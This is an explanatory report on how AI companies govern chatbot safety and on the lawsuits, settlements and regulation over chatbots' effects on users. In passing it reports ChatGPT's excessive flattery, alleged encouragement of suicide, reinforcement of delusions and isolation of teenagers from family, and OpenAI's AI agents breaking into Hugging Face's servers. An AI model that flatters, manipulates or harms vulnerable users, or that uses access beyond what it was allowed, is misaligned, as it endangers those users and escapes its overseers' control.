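Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a business called OpenAI Group, which makes ChatGPT. The business is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, although it held only 26% of the shares when the structure took effect.

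OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). The two states then let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 commitments.

One commitment concerns the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee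 used its powers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either requested delay had anything to do with users' well-being.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. The committee probably relies heavily on what OpenAI chooses to show it. A handful of part-time directors could hardly check each of the company's frequent updates for effects on people that develop slowly.

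Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging a delay that costs their own company money. Kolter does not, and the states required a second director without a seat on the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, to its board and the committee. He observes the company's board but has no vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was worried about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI. His appointment makes the committee more independent, but his main concern is loss of control rather than emotional reliance.

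### What counts as a safety issue

On "safety and security" issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues this rule covers.

The definition of a safety issue could decide what happens to an update like the one that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If such flattery is a safety issue, the directors have to ignore the revenue it might bring and the committee can block the release. If it is a matter of product quality, the directors can weigh revenue as usual and the committee may have no say.

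The committee's remit may extend to users' mental health. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's concerns included the effects of AI models on mental health. OpenAI also promised the two states that it would continue to mitigate risks to teenagers and others, a commitment Not For Private Gain rates as partially met. But neither Kolter nor OpenAI said in these statements how much harm would justify a delay.

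Under Delaware law, users cannot sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is a $25 billion stake. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so Anthropic's stock market listing made such a suit far easier to bring. But shareholders who want more profit can use the same right.

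### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023, the company said its Long-Term Benefit Trust had five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and would gain the right to elect more directors over time, eventually a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

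The trustees get notice of some major corporate decisions, but they can't halt a release. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, which is slow when an update reaches everyone in two days. But they have less reason than OpenAI's overlapping directors to care about lost revenue. Their purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is broad enough to include users' mental health but doesn't mention it.

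### Founder control at Meta, Google and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn decisions about individual posts, but it can't block a chatbot. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it gave up that status the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls.

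A founder with this much power could withdraw a harmful product immediately, even if other shareholders objected, but nobody can force the founder to do so. If Meta's internal documents are accurate about Zuckerberg's position, his safety staff had no one to appeal to when he rejected parental controls.

The table compares these bodies with OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside advisers.

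| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | What it can stop | Are effects on users in its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Safety practices, and data it requests | A model's release | Possibly; "safety and security" has no public definition |
| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | What OpenAI presents to it | Nothing | Yes, explicitly |
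| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors | Not by name |
| Boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Shareholders, with founders controlling the vote | What management reports | Any release, unless the founders replace them | Not by name |

The only body with an explicit remit for users' well-being is also the one with no power.

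### Safety frameworks written for catastrophes

Several companies have published frameworks listing the dangers that would make them delay a model or add protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The first version, from 2023, also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025 and left the subject to its usage policies and rules for model behavior.

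The framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot could cause that much harm without any single dramatic event. One extra death for every 400,000 users would mean 3,000 deaths among 1.2 billion users. But companies might well not detect such an effect with their current methods, so it would not count as measurable. Emotional dependence is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. The criteria make sense for choosing which catastrophes to prepare for, but they exclude most slow psychological harm.

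In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first. For example, the new framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assess "harmful manipulation", but mainly as a danger to large populations or to people making important decisions.

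Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a psychological threshold. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe large-scale harm. This would cover a propaganda campaign, but probably not a pleasant assistant that gradually replaces a lonely person's friends without anyone intending it. The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and xAI had published by the end of 2025 concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of these documents sets a limit for loneliness, delusions or emotional reliance.

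A separate policy for product effects might work better than adding psychological harm to these frameworks, which are easier to apply if they stay narrow. A company could promise, for example, to hold back any update that raises the rate of severe crises by more than 1 in 10,000 users in a randomized test of a stated size. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but staff who objected to a release would no longer have to argue from a feeling that something was off.

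### The Expert Council and adult mode

OpenAI announced the council on October 14, 2025. Its eight members included specialists in psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally. They had helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

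OpenAI presented the council as advisory from the start. According to *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members would pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but the company would "remain responsible for the decisions" it made.

Hours after that announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, and the timing frustrated people inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, the Journal reported.

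In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, known as adult mode. The members unanimously objected, arguing that AI-generated erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

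Some OpenAI employees also warned of compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and chats that displaced real relationships. The company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent. It planned to limit the first version to text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

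Adult mode depended on software that estimated users' ages and at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would mean about 12 million minors misclassified. If ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time and the software recognized every adult correctly, minors would have made up about 1.5% of the people it treated as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

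A stricter check would let fewer children through but would wrongly restrict more adults. If it mistook 5% of 800 million adults for children, 40 million would have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document. Some would reasonably refuse to give that document to a chatbot company they also tell their sexual fantasies.

OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely in early March. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the decision. It still intended to release the feature. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

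The council's influence on this is hard to judge. Its objection wasn't enough in January. It may have helped employees who wanted a delay, but the age check and competing priorities could have caused one anyway. The public learned of the objection only because the Journal reported it.

Calling erotica distasteful doesn't answer OpenAI's appeal to adult freedom. Adults can buy erotic novels, and many would use such a feature without coming to harm. A better age check would also weaken the council's objection about minors, but it wouldn't address the council's other concern, dependence among adults. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply, remember its user and adapt to their moods. Still, the council was making a prediction, and nobody had published a trial of erotic chats on ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran longer after romantic messages, but they studied people who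 had already reported harm.

OpenAI could test the prediction on adult volunteers with verified ages. It would randomly give half of them access for several months, then compare the two groups' emotional reliance and time spent with other people. Such a trial would respect adults' choices better than a ban or a general launch, because later users could find out what they were agreeing to.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. OpenAI gave no reason there, and nothing public connects the change to adult mode. The council would be more useful if OpenAI had to publish the council's formal advice with a written reply. OpenAI could still overrule the council, but it would have to explain why.

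### How little companies publish about use

Advisers and boards need evidence, and much of it has to come from the companies' own researchers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

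They then searched all the titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and AI's influence on behavior. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI, after dividing credit | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Papers on high-risk subjects | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |
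| Papers on behavioral subjects | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues found no behavioral papers on addiction or on relationships with AI. They blame this gap on commercial incentives and on a preoccupation with existential risk, which focuses attention on the model rather than its use. A company that finds its product is addictive hurts its own sales, and plaintiffs may use the finding against it in court.

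The figures only partly support this explanation, because behavioral papers made up the same tiny share of research at the companies and at the universities, which don't sell chatbots. Academics may not have the data for such research and companies may have no motive to do it, or both may have found other subjects more interesting. Companies and universities differed much more in medicine, where the universities published about six times as many papers.

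The search also missed relevant work. Its terms for behavioral research included "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking", but not "loneliness" or "attachment". OpenAI's study of affective use with MIT, which appeared in March 2025, the last month of the sample, is about the subject that Strauss and colleagues found missing. Conversely, a paper on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring system, would count as behavioral even if it had nothing to do with users. The true number is probably still small, but it is not zero.

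Since then, Google DeepMind has published its trial of personalized advice, and Anthropic has published its study of how Claude can distort users' beliefs and values. The companies may have done much more research than they have released. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

### Anthropic's societal impacts team

Anthropic has a research team that studies AI's effects on society, including how people use Claude, which values Claude expresses in real conversations and how AI changes people's work. In 2026 Anthropic made the team part of a new Anthropic Institute, along with its economists and the researchers who test its models for dangerous abilities.

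The team has published uncomfortable results, including that users tend to rate potentially harmful conversations more favorably than other conversations. But Strauss and colleagues point out that the team's main tool, Clio, covered people who use Anthropic's own app and not those who use Claude through other companies' products. If another company builds an AI companion on Claude, the team could miss all of its users.

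Publishing a finding does not give the team the power to act on it. Anthropic's public commitments to delay or restrict a model apply to catastrophic dangers, so evidence that Claude made people lonelier would not trigger them. The team can warn its colleagues, and its publications put some outside pressure on the company. But Anthropic employs the researchers, owns the data and can decide what they release. A written right to publish within, say, six months of finishing a study, after a privacy check, would make the researchers less dependent on managers' goodwill.

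### Departures from OpenAI

Some researchers left OpenAI over its restrictions on publishing. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the restrictions had become too much for him. He also thought some restrictions were reasonable for a company to have, and had helped write OpenAI's.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should build solutions to problems as well as publish research about them. That fairly describes a company's job, but it could justify delaying research on any problem that has no solution yet.

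Other departures are harder to interpret. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, left around the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, reportedly left in August 2026 after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). A month earlier, the head of safety was reportedly leaving too, and OpenAI planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). This could give safety staff more influence over how OpenAI builds its models, but that executive might also settle disagreements between the two groups before they reach the company's other leaders.

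### The October 2026 dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on keeping advanced AI under control, not on how products affect people. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

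The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He wrote that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he did it. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

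Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's inbox. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, but the IT department had failed to act. They said she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the investigation's findings. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, especially when its staff handle private information, and it may know facts it can't publish. But the researchers wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of them as clear. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on sensitive information but had not worked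 out how they applied to an outside investigation.

The same uncertainty could affect research on users. Someone studying emotional reliance at OpenAI may need to discuss unpublished results with clinicians, or show a university team how a classifier fails. If researchers don't know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will stop having these conversations. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would also help protect users' data, since staff would know what they must remove before sharing anything.

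## Lawsuits, regulation and required audits

A company that is being sued usually has to hand over an unpublished study, even one that a worried researcher may have kept quiet about. In *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can obtain the other's internal documents, plaintiffs can demand test results, memos and messages that no outside tester would see. Companies therefore have to consider how a study would look in court before they start it.

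### Four grounds for a lawsuit

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. The company answers for risks it knew about and for those it should have known about. The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. If a safeguard costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of preventing $500 million of harm, leaving it out is negligent. A company that never studies its product can't estimate *P*, but this is a poor excuse. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, including a duty to test.

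A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Under one of California's tests for a defect, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot company that has done no research on how its product affects people would have little evidence for this.

Makers must also warn users of dangers. In California, this duty covers risks that were known or that scientists could have discovered at the time. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a gradual effect on loneliness was discoverable, since detecting it may take a trial with tens of thousands of people.

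The fourth ground is deception. State consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading the public about their products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that calls its chatbot safe without having checked may therefore break the law even if it knows of no harm. It can reduce that risk either by checking or by saying less about safety.

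The first three grounds require proof that the product caused the injury, which is hard for a family with one chat log and no comparison group. A state suing over deception usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person was harmed.

### The Raine case and the coordinated suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company did not intervene.

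OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years and had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts are claims, not court findings. The referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that ChatGPT often steered him toward help and that it repeatedly detected signs of danger.

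Many similar suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more on October 14, 2026. Many of the earlier complaints are now part of coordinated proceeding No. 5431 in San Francisco. Coordination usually lets plaintiffs share discovery, so many families could use a damaging study obtained in one case.

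One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If so, OpenAI could not easily repeat its argument that a user's troubles began before they used ChatGPT. But the lack of another known cause wouldn't prove that the chatbot was responsible. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversations led them into psychosis.

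An important early ruling on these theories came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Rulings at this stage assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this one did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided that question.

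### Nine states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. These suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts, so judges in nine states may rule differently on similar claims.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also say its flattery and imitation of human emotion served to increase engagement and dependence, and they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

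Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities about personal matters (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Common Sense Media's tests only partly support this. ChatGPT usually encouraged testers in a crisis to tell a trusted adult, but rarely did so when the worry was their attachment to ChatGPT.

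OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for every AI company, not just one. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections over the past year. The argument about prior crises is weaker against a deception claim than against a family's suit, because the states can focus on what OpenAI said. The new protections may reduce a penalty, but those added in 2026 can't show that a statement made in 2025 was true.

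The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. This demand has little to do with users' moods or relationships. More suits may follow, since 42 states led by New York are investigating the company.

### What Meta's research did in court

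The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for telling the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million.

That month Meta also went on trial in Oakland, California, against four states that accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by young people and of hiding the risks. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, obtained through discovery, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs on a related legal question. Meta denied the allegations and settled eight days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never ruled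 on what the research showed. After the settlement, the attorney general of Washington, DC, said that Meta's own research had confirmed that its platforms were addictive and harmful, News From The States reported.

One of the studies resembles the trial in which Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI. In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing that Reuters described in November 2025, the participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, but Meta ended the project. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, because people who know they have given up an app may expect to feel better. But if Meta doubted the result for that reason, it could have run a better study.

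Meta agreed in the settlement to pay the states up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The often-quoted figure of $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day unless a parent raises the limit, and will block their access overnight by default.

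The settlement also provides for five years of independent audits. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and messages, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must plan how to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

After an hour with the text, Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, said he saw no real disclosure of harm and no monitoring of internal data (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). The auditor's powers partly address his objections, but they exist to check whether Meta carries out the agreed changes, so Meta could pass by applying the two-hour limit perfectly even if teenagers became no happier. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, also pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.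 The public may learn more from a research foundation on teenagers' well-being online, which Scientific American lists among the settlement's results.

### When it pays not to look

If internal research can cost a company this much, its lawyers may advise against doing any. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a popular feature harms people. If the feature is harmful and the company never studied it, the company expects to pay $100 million in damages. If a study had found the harm and the company kept the feature anyway, it would expect to pay $300 million, because juries can punish companies for knowingly ignoring a danger. Removing the feature would reduce the damages to $20 million but cost $150 million in lost revenue. The study would cost $1 million.

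If the company studies the feature and removes it when it proves harmful, its expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × (150 + 20) = $35 million. The table compares the company's choices under four sets of rules. The penalty for not testing is $100 million and applies only if the harm becomes known. Under the shield, nobody can use the study in court.

| Rules | Don't study | Study, and remove the feature if harmful | Study, and keep the feature anyway | Cheapest choice |
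|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | $20 million | $35 million | $61 million | Don't study |
| Penalty for not testing | $40 million | $35 million | $61 million | Study and remove |
| Legal shield for research | $20 million | $35 million | $21 million | Don't study |
| Penalty and shield | $40 million | $35 million | $21 million | Study and keep |

Without special rules, the company does best by not studying whether the feature is harmful. If the feature were less valuable, so that removing it cost only $50 million, studying it and removing it if harmful would cost $15 million, less than not studying it. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive not to study the features that earn the most.

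The "should have known" standard in negligence law already partly penalizes companies for not testing. Its effect is limited because the plaintiff has to show what a proper test would have found, and for a slow or rare effect, only the company may have enough users and data to show that.

### Did Meta cut its research?

Some evidence suggests that legal risk restricted Meta's research. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce its liability. A month earlier, former employees had told a US Senate panel that Meta suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the lawyers' advice routine, said nobody had destroyed any findings, and pointed to nearly 180 studies it had approved since 2022 on subjects such as youth safety.

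This is good evidence that lawyers shaped the research, but it doesn't show that the total amount of research fell. The number of approved studies isn't conclusive either, since a company could approve many harmless studies and refuse the few that worried it. The Facebook study ended before most of the lawsuits began, so fear of bad publicity may be enough to stop research.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. The Raine suit did not stop it from publishing new mental health tests and estimates of users in distress two months later. It does not appear to have updated those estimates since, but outsiders can't tell whether lawyers played a part. Disclosure does carry a legal risk, since the October complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests such agents.

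### Protecting research without protecting neglect

Lawmakers could protect AI companies' research from use in lawsuits. Since 2005, US federal law has kept out of court much of the analysis that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, while patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar law for chatbots could protect a team's analysis of what went wrong but leave chat logs and release decisions open to discovery.

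In the example above, though, when companies had complete protection and faced a penalty for not testing, their cheapest option was to find a harm and do nothing about it. Protection should therefore depend on what a company does after it finds a harm. A company might keep its protection only if it reported a serious finding to a regulator within 30 days and published the study within a year.

Mandatory testing would remove the advantage companies gain from not knowing how their products affect people, but regulators would have to set a minimum sample size. Under a vague duty to "test for loneliness", a company could comply with a test of 100 people per group, and a test that small would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time. The company could then advertise that it had found no significant harm.

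Mandatory publication would make it harder to ignore a bad result. It works best if companies have to register a study before they know the results. Sponsors of many drug trials in the United States have had to do this since 2007, and they must later post the results in a public database. With a similar register of experiments on users' well-being, outsiders could see which studies a company had started and never reported. The register could keep the details sealed until the product launched, since companies would object to revealing their plans to competitors.

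### Rules that require companies to measure

Existing rules contain parts of these remedies. The table lists the main ones that bear on product effects.

| Rule | Date | What companies must find out or report |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders to seven companies | September 2025 | How they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers |
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | In force January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, and how often they referred users to crisis services |
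| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | In force August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Large-scale risks from the model, and serious incidents |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services | First published as a draft in December 2025 | Users' emotional state and their dependence on the service |

The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It can compel answers, but it can't use these orders to make a company run a study, so a company that had never measured emotional reliance could truthfully say so. The FTC may also take years to publish its findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

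California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. The state will publish data from the annual reports, but the number of crisis referrals is as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of hotline displays, because it would rise if a company gained users. Even a rise in referrals per user wouldn't show whether more users were suicidal or the chatbot had become better at noticing them. The law doesn't require companies to report loneliness, delusions or dependence.

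Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a company can violate it without meaning to. But a regulator would need evidence of the effect, and the ban itself doesn't require anyone to collect it.

A second EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to what is missing. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether they seriously harm people's mental well-being, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply only after the European Commission designates a service. Lawmakers wrote them for platforms and search engines, so they fit chatbots imperfectly.

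China's draft went furthest in requiring companies to look at individual users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when someone showed extreme distress or signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services would need a safety assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. To comply, a provider would need to monitor every user's emotional state, which is a serious intrusion. False alarms, which make rare conditions hard to count, would also lead providers to intervene with healthy people.

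### The White House Accord

The broadest promise of outside audits in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

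It is too early to say whether the audits will cover effects on users. The auditors are due a month before the standards, and an audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Most of the companies' safety frameworks set no limit for emotional reliance or delusions, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without learning anything about either problem. The group also excludes companies that specialize in AI companions.

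Even a fairly small audit of product effects could be useful. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it has never published the error rates of the classifier behind that estimate. Clinicians working for an auditor could estimate the share of correct flags to within about two percentage points by reading the conversations of 2,000 randomly chosen flagged users. They would need another sample to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. The auditor could also ask for a list of every experiment that measured users' well-being, including those the company stopped early.

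A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face no direct penalty. But states could sue it for deception if it falsely tells the public that outsiders audit its safety, or if it presents a cybersecurity audit as proof that its chatbot is good for teenagers.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Lawsuits and fines also deter a company less when it has little money to lose. One example is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in Delaware (case number 26-11603). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) confirmed the filing, which lets the company keep operating while it looks for a buyer under court supervision. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.AI's intellectual property.

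A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, though usually not against other defendants. People with unpaid claims then generally share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Disney's $20 million and the $10 million opening bid for the rest of the business total $30 million. If injured users held valid claims worth $500 million and nobody else had any, they would get at most 6 cents on the dollar from the sale, though insurance might pay more.

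A company with $30 million would lose no more from a $500 million verdict than from a $30 million one, so it has too little reason to take care or to study its product. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. Regulators could require companies that make companion apps to carry insurance, since an insurer would want evidence about the risks before setting a price. Mandatory testing before launch would also help, because it doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay afterward.

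According to *An Update on Character.ai*, the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their chats and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. But under the $10 million offer, the bidder would acquire the chats without users' renewed consent. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed in November, and nobody has said in court who runs or invests in the fund behind it, according to Brinsa, whose commentary is the main public source for these details.

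Brinsa also reports that on November 17 the judge ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer who can advise the court on such a transfer. States told the court that minors had used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. Much of what children wrote is therefore probably stored under accounts labeled as adult, and a rule that removed only the chats of users known to be children would miss it.

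Deleting everything would protect users' privacy best, but it could destroy evidence that families need for their claims and that researchers could use to study how attachments to chatbots form. The court could have an independent custodian keep a sealed copy for legal claims and approved research, and bar the buyer from reading old chats or training models on them unless the user agrees. The buyer would then probably pay less, leaving less money for the people with claims against the company.
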